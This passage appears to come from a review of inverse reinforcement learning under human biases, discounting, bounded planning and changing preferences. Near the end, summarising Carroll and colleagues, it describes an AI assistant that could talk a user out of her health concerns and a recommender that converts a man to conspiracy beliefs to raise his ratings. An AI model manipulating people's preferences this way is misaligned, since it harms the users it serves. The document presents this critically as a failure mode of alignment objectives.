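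Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer finally gives the true reward. The loss is about 4.2 (ln 64) if the observer considers all 64 candidates equally likely, 0.7 if the true reward gets a 50% chance, and 6.9 if it gets a one-in-a-thousand chance. Misleading evidence can therefore leave an observer with a worse score than no evidence.

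### Biases that reveal more than perfect planning

With enough steps, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias. A person with prospect bias plans perfectly for a distorted version of the reward, which may be why the observer learns no more from them than from a perfectly rational person.

At 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist with ω = 3.16, who would treat an even chance of getting 1 or nothing as a 96% chance of getting 1. The illusion of control with n = 0.1 came second, and Boltzmann choice with β = 10 came third. An n below 1 reverses the illusion, and at 0.1 the person thinks an action's possible results are about equally likely. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference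 worse, so a biased person can reveal more than a rational one but doesn't always.

A driving simulation shows how this happens. A car has to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are driving, while keeping close to its target speed. The driver gives speed one of four weights, and an observer tries to infer which. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they go off the road to try to overtake the car in front, because they don't look far enough ahead to see that merging works out better.

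The observer's log loss fell by 0.004 with the seven-step driver, by 0.562 with the five-step driver and by 0.696 with the three-step driver. Dividing four equally likely candidates into groups of one and three would reduce the loss by 0.562, and dividing them into two pairs would reduce it by 0.693. The short-sighted drivers therefore seem to have revealed only which of two groups their weight belonged to. A faster method that returns a single best estimate showed a similar pattern. The similarity between its estimate and the true weights was 0.999 for three steps, 0.940 for five and 0.350 for seven, although Chan and colleagues had started its search at the true weights.

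A good plan often suits many different goals, so an observer learns little from it about which goal the planner has. Chan and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a biased or noisy agent can reveal arbitrarily more about its reward than a perfect planner's does. In one of their proofs, a perfect planner behaves identically under every candidate reward, while an agent with an artificial bias uses a different policy for each, so an observer can identify its reward exactly. Another proof relies on the fact that a noisy agent's choices reveal how much better the better option is.

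### The same biases mistaken for noise

An observer has to know about a person's bias to benefit from it. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 when the person had a different bias. This mistake worsened the inference by far more than the inference varied between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

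In one example, a small grid represents a frozen lake, with a large reward at the top and a small one at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom because the top is farther away than that. An observer who assumes the person acts nearly optimally, with some random errors, wrongly infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, and becomes more confident of this with each further step the person takes toward the bottom.

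In many cases, an observer who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who treated the bias as noise. The same was true of an observer who mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor (γ), or the other way round. An approximate model may therefore be enough to avoid the worst errors, but Chan and colleagues add that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model of the bias.

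Chan and colleagues' simulations leave much untested. Each simulated person had a single bias of constant strength, which the researchers chose from a list they wrote, and lived in a small world with few possible rewards. Real people mix several biases, including some that nobody has described yet, and may have different biases in different situations. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot learns more about what they want, but they did not test this with people.

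### Agents that plan only part of the way

Altering a term of the Bellman equation describes the effects of limited thinking but not the thought process that produces them. An agent that ignores rewards more than five steps ahead would never fetch a key for a door twenty steps away, whereas people do fetch such keys, even when they haven't worked out the rest of the route.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models this directly. The agent has a goal and draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will consider before it stops planning. As it searches for a route, it tends to explore the situation with the shortest estimated total distance, meaning the distance to that situation plus a rough guess of the distance left to the goal. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the plan that leads to the promising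 situation it considered last. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then plans again with a new budget.

The observer reverses this process, starting with a set of hypotheses that each pair a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of that plan. The observer therefore does not have to compute a complete plan for every possible goal, which would be infeasible in larger problems.

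In one test, an agent in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. It needs to collect two more keys first, but it uses its only key on the first door in its way and can never reach the gem. The algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner with limited computation could easily have made that mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that machines will learn how people fail at their goals and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

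They compared their method on four kinds of problem with Bayesian IRL, which used the Boltzmann formula. The table gives the share of trials in which each method ranked the true goal first, given three quarters of the agent's actions. The last column is for a version of Bayesian IRL that had access to the agent's whole route in advance, which helped determine where it concentrated its calculations.

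| Problem | Possible goals | Partial planning | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The 33% and the 5% are what guessing would achieve. Ordinary Bayesian IRL couldn't finish its calculations in these problems, and once it had the advance look, it did slightly better than the partial-planning model. At this stage of the trials, the main advantage of the partial-planning model was that it made the computation feasible. The model also recognised goals sooner. After a quarter of the actions in the maze, it was right 74% of the time, against 44% for Bayesian IRL with the advance look. However, the same model had generated the suboptimal routes in these trials, which presumably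 helped it.

Two smaller tests involved people. Eight people watched ten routes through the maze and reported what they thought the agent wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the partial-planning method's and at only 0.51 with Bayesian IRL's. Under the Boltzmann formula, an agent is fairly likely to undo its last few moves by accident, so Bayesian IRL still gave the wrong gem as the likely goal after the agent had turned back. Five other people solved the problems themselves, and the partial-planning method identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

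In all these trials, the observer had to pick one goal from a short list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead generates candidate goals from the agent's actions. If someone puts the letter i on top of the letter n, the algorithm might propose "pink" as the word they are spelling. Its model of the agent also combines limited search with Boltzmann choice, so the agent can both plan badly and make mistakes when acting. Neither method estimates how much the agent wants its goal compared with other things, as a reward function would.

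### Inferring how much an agent computed

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer an agent's rewards and its computation budget together. To show why, they describe an agent that can walk through a maze to a blue star or an orange one. When both are easy to find, it goes to the orange star. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away, but finding the route takes more searching, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann formula can't explain the change, because it depends only on the value of each option, which is the same in both mazes. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead would make these same choices.

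If the observer doesn't know the budget, the probability of an action is an average over all possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ P(budget) · P(a | s, R, budget)

The observer adjusts the rewards and the distribution of budgets until they make the observed actions as probable as possible. This requires simulating the agent's thinking at every budget. Many planning methods are "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. With these methods, the observer doesn't need a separate simulation for each budget, because a 20-step simulation also produces the answers for every smaller number of steps.

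Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents that walked through a maze with five exits and searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. Their model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 moves ahead. It also recovered these budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates did not differ significantly between the agents. They conclude that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards. So the rewards were harder to recover than the budgets, even with the correct model of the agents' limits.

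The results for humans were less clear. In one game, a speaker describes a colour and a listener has to pick it out from three. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener will understand them. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann model 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for a model that varied how far the search relied on the player's first instincts and 42.1% for a model with no search.

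The inferred budgets make sense. They were larger for stronger chess players, for people who faced stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time per move. In the colour game, they indicated that speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds. But the researchers assumed that chess players want to win, rather than inferring this from their moves. The human data therefore support the idea that behaviour can reveal how much people think, but they don't show whether knowing this helps an observer find out what people want.

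### Learning the bias from data

An observer might try to learn a person's bias from the data, along with the reward, instead of guessing the bias in advance. This requires further assumptions, because if the planner can be anything, any reward can fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

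One method represents the planner with a neural network. The network's structure imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation, but training can adjust the details. If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, they first train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour from those rewards. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the unknown rewards until its output matches the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. If the observer knows no rewards, they first train the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, so that it starts out rational. They then adjust both the network and the rewards to fit the real data, and the network becomes biased only as far as needed to fit.

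Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of the people were overconfident about where their moves would take them, some were underconfident, some were short-sighted and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also chose with Boltzmann noise. Each method used 8,000 demonstrations, and the observer who knew some rewards knew them for 7,000 of these. The score is the true reward that an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred one, as a percentage of the maximum:

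| What the observer assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Same planner throughout, some rewards known | 90% |
| Same planner throughout, person close to optimal | 85–86% |
| Same planner throughout, nothing else | −4% to 3% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, an observer who correctly assumed an optimal person scored 98%, against about 87% for the observer who learned the planner from known rewards. The exact calculation also scored between 96% and 99% for most of the people who had a bias but no noise, even though it wrongly treated them as optimal, because an observer in these grids only has to find the best square and most of the biased people ended up there. When the person was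 noisy but unbiased, the same calculation scored 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers will need to combine learning with knowledge of particular biases, at least until neural networks become better at planning.

The last row of the table shows that the inferred rewards were worthless without a starting point close to optimality. Yet one version of this method predicted what an optimal person would do in new grids 72% of the time, compared with 62% to 64% for the versions that found good rewards. Choosing a method by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the one that inferred the person's rewards least accurately.

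Like Chan and colleagues, Shah and colleagues used only simulated people. They also acknowledge that their first assumption is strong, because people have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. For example, a student may underestimate how long a paper will take but be very good at estimating how long it takes to cook dinner.

### Agents that are still learning what they like

All the methods so far treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but it can change as they learn. Someone new to a town may try eight restaurants before settling on one, and an observer who counts every visit equally will overestimate how much they like the other seven. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically. A learner acts repeatedly and finds out after each action how rewarding it was. An observer sees the actions but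 not the rewards, and has to estimate the reward function while the learner is still learning.

How well the observer can do depends on how the learner learns. In one version, the only assumption is that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by assuming that the learner's most recent action is worth 1 and every other action 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who acted on these estimates would fall short by at most 1 more in total than the learner did. With several states, the extra shortfall is at most 1 per state.

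In general, an observer can't learn all of a person's preferences from their behaviour. Someone who watches a thriller every evening from the start may like only thrillers or like all films equally. Observing them for longer won't reduce the error in the observer's estimate, because their behaviour never changes. Similarly, someone who quickly learns what they like may settle on a favourite before showing anything about their other preferences.

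In the other version, the learner follows the Boltzmann formula at every step, using their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. The observer can then count how often the learner picks each kind of film and infer the differences in reward from the ratios, as with fruit and cake. Choices from the early evenings, when the estimates are poor, distort the counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows hardly any faster. The observer's average error after 10,000 evenings would then be roughly a tenth of what it was after 100.

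The guarantee covers only the steps after the learner has tried every action at least once, and it weakens if the learner takes some actions very rarely. It also requires that β stay constant and that the observer know it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer can also come close to the learner's eventual choice probabilities under a different measure of error, with a bound that doesn't depend on rare actions.

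The Boltzmann formula does not itself model exploration. The learner it describes mostly picks what currently seems best, whereas people who are exploring often pick what they know least about. If a viewer watches five documentaries in a row to find out whether they like the genre, an observer who counts choices will take this as evidence that they do.

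## Cravings, moods and other transient motives

Cravings, moods and impulses are transient motives, which move a person only while they last. Someone who watches five documentaries and finds that they dislike them has instead discovered a taste they already had. An observer who sees someone act on a transient motive has to decide whether it belongs in the reward function.

From outside, a transient motive is easy to confuse with a change of mind. Someone may take cake because they are hungry, and not want any an hour after dinner. They may plan on Monday to have fruit on Friday and then take the cake on Friday, although they are no hungrier than they were on Monday. Or they may gradually lose their sweet tooth and never get it back. Researchers write these down in different ways:

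- A motive that depends on the body is a state-dependent reward. The state includes hunger, so R(hungry, cake) can differ from R(not hungry, cake), but the reward function as a whole never changes.
- A preference that reverses as a reward comes near is a matter of discounting. The rewards stay the same, but the weight d(t) that the person gives to a reward t steps away doesn't shrink by the same factor at every step, as γᵗ does.
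- A lasting change in what the person wants needs a reward function that changes over time. It is written R_θ, where θ stands for whatever in the person determines how they judge things.

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, distinguishes lasting tastes from "visceral factors", which are bodily motives such as hunger, thirst, pain, moods, emotions and drug cravings. Visceral factors rise and fall with circumstances, often within hours, and feel good or bad in themselves. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and alter behaviour permanently. Loewenstein writes the value of a good as v(x, a, t), where x is what the person consumes, a is the strength of the visceral factor and t is the delay.

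### Cake on hungry evenings

The person was hungry on 40 of the 100 evenings and chose cake over fruit on 28 of those 40. If they are Boltzmann-rational, the scaled reward gap on the hungry evenings is ln(28/12) ≈ 0.85 in favour of cake. On the other 60 evenings they chose cake only twice, so the gap is ln(58/2) ≈ 3.4 in favour of fruit. Pooling all the evenings gave 0.85 in favour of fruit, which describes neither kind of evening. The two gaps of 0.85 match only by coincidence. The 3.4 has a standard error of about 0.7 because it is based on only two cake choices.

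The split model predicts much better than the pooled one. An observer who always guesses the more likely snack is right on 86 evenings with the split model and 70 with the pooled model. The data are about a trillion times as probable under the split model, which has only one more parameter to fit.

But the observer still doesn't know what the person values. Perhaps the two numbers measure the person's values directly, and they value cake more when they are hungry and fruit more when they aren't. Or perhaps they value fruit more by 3.4 every evening, and hunger pushes them towards cake by about 4.2 without changing what they value. Or perhaps they value cake more by 0.85 every evening, and guilt pushes them towards fruit by the same 4.2 whenever they aren't hungry. Every sequence of choices has the same probability under all three explanations, yet someone shopping for this person should buy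 both snacks in the first case, only fruit in the second and only cake in the third.

### Why preferences reverse as a reward comes near

In hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is d days away is worth r/(1 + kd) now, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1 and someone can have 6 now or 10 in two days. The 10 is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3 now, so they take the 6. Five days earlier, the 6 would have been five days away and worth 6/6 = 1, and the 10 would have been seven days away and worth 10/8 = 1.25, so they would have planned to wait for the 10. Their preference changes when the smaller reward is two days away and both are worth 2.

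An exponential discounter can't reverse their choice like this. Five days ahead, they compare 6γ⁵ with 10γ⁷. Dividing both by γ⁵ gives 6 and 10γ², the same values they compare on the day. They wait in both cases if γ is above about 0.77, and take the 6 in both if it is below.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates a result from the economist Robert Strotz in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes preferences reverse as time passes. People in experiments do reverse their preferences in this way, which is one reason many behavioural scientists think hyperbolic discounting describes them better.

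Fruit and cake may arrive at the same time, but their effects are spread differently over time. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, illustrate this with a simplified formula in which the present counts in full and everything later counts half. A "vice", such as cake, is worth 100 when the person gets it and 100 in the next period, while a "virtue", such as fruit, is worth 25 and then 200. If the person chooses on the spot, the vice is worth 150 (100 + 50) and the virtue 125 (25 + 100). If the person chooses one period ahead, everything counts half, so the virtue is worth more, at 112.5 compared with 100 for the vice.

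### Naive and sophisticated agents

An agent may or may not foresee that its preferences will reverse. A naive agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what its later selves will do and chooses the best action given that prediction.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits one step after the exercise, and 0 for going home. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

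A naive person buys a gym membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't use it and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and so buys the membership and exercises. The three behave differently even though they have the same rewards and discounting. If they discounted exponentially, they would act alike.

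An observer who assumes that people plan consistently will misread a naive person. If someone pays for a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising, the observer will probably think they either made a mistake or value the membership itself.

### Giving in on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* tries to infer an agent's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In its restaurant puzzle, the agent walks around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at the door but disappointing afterwards.

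One walker takes the shortest route to a café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A fixed preference for either place is hard to square with this, because the doughnut shop has another branch closer to where the walker started. The behaviour makes sense if the walker is naive, preferring the café from a distance and not foreseeing that the doughnut would be more tempting up close. Another walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would if they foresaw temptation on the direct route.

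The agents choose by the Boltzmann formula and discount hyperbolically. When a naive agent imagines a choice it will make three steps from now, it discounts the options from the present, so the three-step delay is included. A sophisticated agent sets that delay to zero, because it will be discounting from the moment of choice when it actually chooses.

The observer doesn't know the rewards, the agent's beliefs about which restaurants are open, the constant k, the amount of noise, or whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or not a discounter at all. It starts by treating every value within set limits as equally likely, then computes the posterior probability of each combination.

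If the observer knows that the walker who gave in had accurate beliefs, it concludes that they are either very noisy or naive. If they are naive, they must prefer the café to the doughnut shop, since they set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts. The observer could not infer this upper limit from an agent who simply ate at the café. The detour also implies an upper limit, because someone who liked the café enough could have taken the direct route without giving in.

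In one test, the agent eats doughnuts on two of three occasions and reaches the café by the detour on the third. The observer assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, and this rises if the observer's prior gives less weight to high noise. An observer that doesn't model time inconsistency concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of later choices less certain.

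Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman compared these conclusions with human judgments. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips on which it had gone to the café. These people rated explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the first walker and to avoiding temptation for the second. Another 50 people saw the three occasions, and 54% judged that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split, but most of these people evidently didn't just count meals.

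Here, "prefers the café" means that the café's rewards are higher when the observer adds them up without discounting. The model therefore treats impatience as a distortion of what the agent wants. Its designers assumed this, and the walks can't confirm it.

### Two systems

Psychologists often describe decisions as the work of two systems, a fast, automatic "system 1" and a slow, deliberate "system 2". *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives each system its own reward function. In the paper's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1's reward is 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the smoothie, while system 2's is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the smoothie.

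The dieter maximises system 2's reward minus the effort of self-control, which is a constant ψ times the system 1 reward they give up. The doughnut scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so they choose kale only if ψ is at most 2. Ordering for tomorrow multiplies system 1's rewards by its discount factor of 0.6 and system 2's by 0.99, which raises the limit on ψ to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 will eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

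Peysakhovich then simulated dieters on a grid containing one doughnut and one kale smoothie. Dieters who started far from the doughnut walked around it to reach the smoothie, while those who started close ate the doughnut. He gave a standard IRL method 50 of these walks and the correct discount factors. The method inferred that the dieters like doughnuts, because it could not otherwise explain why any of them ate one. A helper relying on this inference would offer a doughnut to someone trying to avoid them. An IRL method with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 likes doughnuts.

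The conclusion can depend on whether the model assumes that system 1 takes account of the restraint system 2 will exercise later. When Peysakhovich fitted the version that ignores later restraint to dieters whose system 1 took account of it, the conclusion was also wrong. Fitting the other version to dieters whose system 1 ignored later restraint still gave the right order of preferences.

Peysakhovich argues that this model has the advantage of giving a clear answer to whether an intervention helps someone, whereas with a hyperbolic discounter one first has to decide which moment's preferences count. But the answer is clear only because he assumes, as he acknowledges, that system 2's reward is the person's true utility.

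### What a hyperbolic discounter leaves open

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may be unable to advise them. Suppose a hungry person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and their choices show a scaled gap of 0.85 in favour of cake over fruit. Let x be the extra pleasure cake gives tonight, and y the difference it makes tomorrow. The observer knows only that x + y/2 = 0.85. Cake might be worth an extra 0.85 tonight and have no later effects, or it might be worth an extra 2.85 tonight and 4 less than fruit tomorrow.

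Using the person's own discounting, the observer can predict tonight's choice equally well from either reward. But the observer learns only that the person will often eat cake, including when they would be better off without it. To advise them, the observer might ask what a consistent planner with the same rewards would do. With γ = 0.9, the planner would eat the cake in the first case. It would refuse the cake in the second, because 2.85 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.75.

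Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies for a consistent planner. The only exception is when the planner and the agent discount the first step equally, and even then the ambiguity arises in some environments if their discounting differs later. The result covers naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with Boltzmann noise, and it holds even with unlimited data.

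The theorem allows a separate reward for every state and action. An observer can learn more by assuming that cake is worth the same to someone whether they order it a week ahead or take it off the table. Seen from a week away, the advantage of cake is 0.85/8 ≈ 0.11 in the first case above and 2.85/8 − 4/9 ≈ −0.09 in the second, so in the second case the person would more often order fruit. The observer in the restaurant study could rely on a similar assumption, since each restaurant kept the same rewards however far away the walker started.

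### Snacks ordered a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen ran almost exactly this test in Amsterdam. They asked people at work to choose a free snack to receive in a week. The options were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and coated nuts). A week later, without mentioning the first choice, they asked what each person wanted now.

They varied hunger by visiting just after lunch or late in the afternoon, which gave four groups of 50. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is calculated from the numbers of people who changed their minds, and the paper's own figures differ from it by about two points in places.

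| First visit | Second visit | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 42–44% | about 82% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | about 70% |

People who expected to be hungry when they ate ordered more unhealthy snacks, so they took their future state into account. But their state when ordering also affected their choices. Among people who would be eating after lunch, those who ordered while hungry chose more unhealthy snacks than those who ordered after lunch. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, a failure to imagine how one will feel in a different state.

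Delay had an effect separate from hunger. In the last group, people had just eaten on both occasions, yet the share choosing junk food rose from 26% to about 70%. Across the four groups, between 62% and 82% of those who had ordered fruit switched, compared with at most 8% of those who had ordered something unhealthy. A realistic behavioural model seems to need both hunger and discounting, because hunger alone can't explain this shift towards junk food and discounting alone can't explain why present hunger changed an order for next week.

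Loewenstein doubts that discounting is the right general explanation for impulsiveness. Hyperbolic discounting applies to all rewards alike, but people are most impulsive about food, sex, drugs and whatever they want when angry or afraid. It also doesn't explain why the smell of biscuits from a shop makes people buy them, or why children in Walter Mischel's experiments found it harder to wait for a better treat when they could see the treats.

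He also cites Jay Christensen-Szalanski's study of pregnant women. Most said in advance that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, but most of those women changed their minds once labour began. If hyperbolic discounting were the cause, some should have changed their minds as labour approached, but none did. The pain itself seems to have changed what they chose. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so experience hadn't taught them to predict the change.

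On Loewenstein's account, a nearby reward causes impulsiveness only when it arouses an appetite. This might explain the reversal among the Amsterdam workers who had just had lunch, if expecting a chocolate bar at once is enough to make someone want it. An observer could then treat having the chocolate within reach as part of the state and explain the reversal without any unusual discounting. The two explanations differ for rewards that arouse no appetite, such as a bank transfer, where only unusual discounting would predict a reversal.

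Loewenstein expects hunger to make people impatient for food but not for money that they can't spend on food. However, the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* reports an experiment in which hunger also affected decisions about non-food items. People chose between smaller amounts now and larger amounts later of chocolate bars, money and song downloads.

### Whether a craving is an error

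The best evidence that cravings make people act against their own interests is that people often say so themselves. Loewenstein describes a former heroin addict who rushed out to buy the drug knowing it would be a disaster. He distinguishes an action's actual value, which the person's behaviour implies, from its desired value, which reflects what they see as in their interest. He proposes that the gap grows as the craving gets stronger.

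But acting on a strong bodily motive isn't always a mistake. Food does more good to a hungry person, and painkillers are only useful to someone in pain. Loewenstein agrees that rational choice has to take these states into account, and that people handle mild ones fairly well. A slightly sleepy person who leaves work early may be doing the sensible thing, whereas a driver who falls asleep at the wheel hasn't made a decision.

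A calmer judgment is not always better informed. If people underestimate how pain will affect them, a woman who planned to give birth without anaesthesia but asks for it during labour may know something she didn't know when she made the plan. An observer who always sided with the earlier plan would overrule her when her judgment may be better informed.

Some of these cases are errors by the person's own standards. A hungry shopper who buys more than they can eat has predicted wrongly, and will probably agree once they are full. The Amsterdam workers who were hungry on both visits are harder to judge. They were hungry when they ordered, so they knew how hunger felt, but they still ordered somewhat more fruit than they later took. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, and suggest that the workers wanted to impose a restraint on their future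 selves that they wouldn't accept now.

The snack choices are compatible with two interpretations. The advance order may show what these people value, and the snack may have been a lapse. Or they may have enjoyed the chocolate, and restraint is easy to choose ahead of time. Some people pay in advance to remove a temptation, which is some evidence for the first interpretation. Philosophers have also asked whether a desire that someone doesn't value should count.

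### Rewards that change for good

A lasting change in preferences raises a further problem, because the old preferences don't return. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant could obey either request, or gradually talk her out of worrying about her health so that she ends up satisfied.

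Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending the Markov decision process so that both the situation s and the person's cognitive state θ can change at each step, partly in response to what the assistant does. Each θ has its own reward function. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but the material turns him into a believer who rates more of it at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. This seems plainly bad, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe an influence most people would welcome, so the mathematics can't distinguish the two cases.

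They compare eight objectives that a helper might adopt:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Encourages the helper to make them easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Encourages this even more, since earlier wishes don't count |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early wishes and leave them unhappy later |
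| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the helper | Gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the helper doesn't alter how they change | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the helper can do, and still allows clickbait |
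| Privileged | One version of the person, selected as correct | Someone has to select it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version they could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues classify the restaurant study's correction of biases as privileged reward. Someone shopping for a hungry person faces the same choice on a smaller scale when deciding whether the person's preference for fruit or for cake should count as the real one. The examples are small and the researchers chose the numbers, so the comparison shows how each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

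Before choosing between old and new preferences, an observer has to know that a lasting change took place. A reward function that can change every evening can fit any behaviour, so the observer has to assume that tastes change slowly. Dates would then help to tell a lasting change from a craving, but the table of 100 evenings doesn't include them. If someone ate cake only in the first month, and later took fruit even when hungry, they have probably lost their taste for cake. If they go back to cake whenever they are hungry, a craving is the better explanation.

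*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population, whose values can drift over generations or shift abruptly when conditions change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people hold preferences on several time scales at once, so a system that satisfies the ones they express today may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

Evidence from real people shows how hard it is to recognise a lasting change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks changed their answers to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so more often when each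 patient had several points in their favour.

Some of this must be noise, since people saw the same pair twice in one sitting. But models fitted to each session also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests more than random error. Some people came to rely on fewer considerations over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that methods that learn only from choices are poorly suited to telling them apart.

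## What happens when the assumed model of the errors is wrong

No behavioural model describes a real person exactly. An observer can add hunger, hyperbolic discounting and limited planning, and the person will still do things for reasons the observer left out. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If slight errors in the model cause only slight errors in the reward, researchers can get closer to what people want by gradually improving their models. Otherwise, misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the way the person really chooses, may be an insurmountable problem.

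Chan and colleagues found that an observer who mistakes a systematic bias for random noise can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour altogether, but that is a large mistake. To measure the effect of small mistakes, we first need a way to tell whether two reward functions are close.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The length of the difference between two reward functions is the obvious measure of how far apart they are, but it can be large when they express the same preference and small when they express opposite ones. Rewards of 1 for fruit and 0 for cake express the same preference as rewards of 100 and 0, although they are 99 apart. Rewards of 0.01 for fruit and 0 for cake express the opposite preference to rewards of 0 and 0.01, although they are only about 0.014 apart.

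A better test is whether two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a weaker one is whether they agree on which policies are best. In the flat with three rooms, the rewards (100, 0, 99) and (100, 99, 0) pass the weaker test because the kitchen is best under both, but they fail the stronger one because they rank the other two rooms in opposite orders. Neither test distinguishes a small error from a large one.

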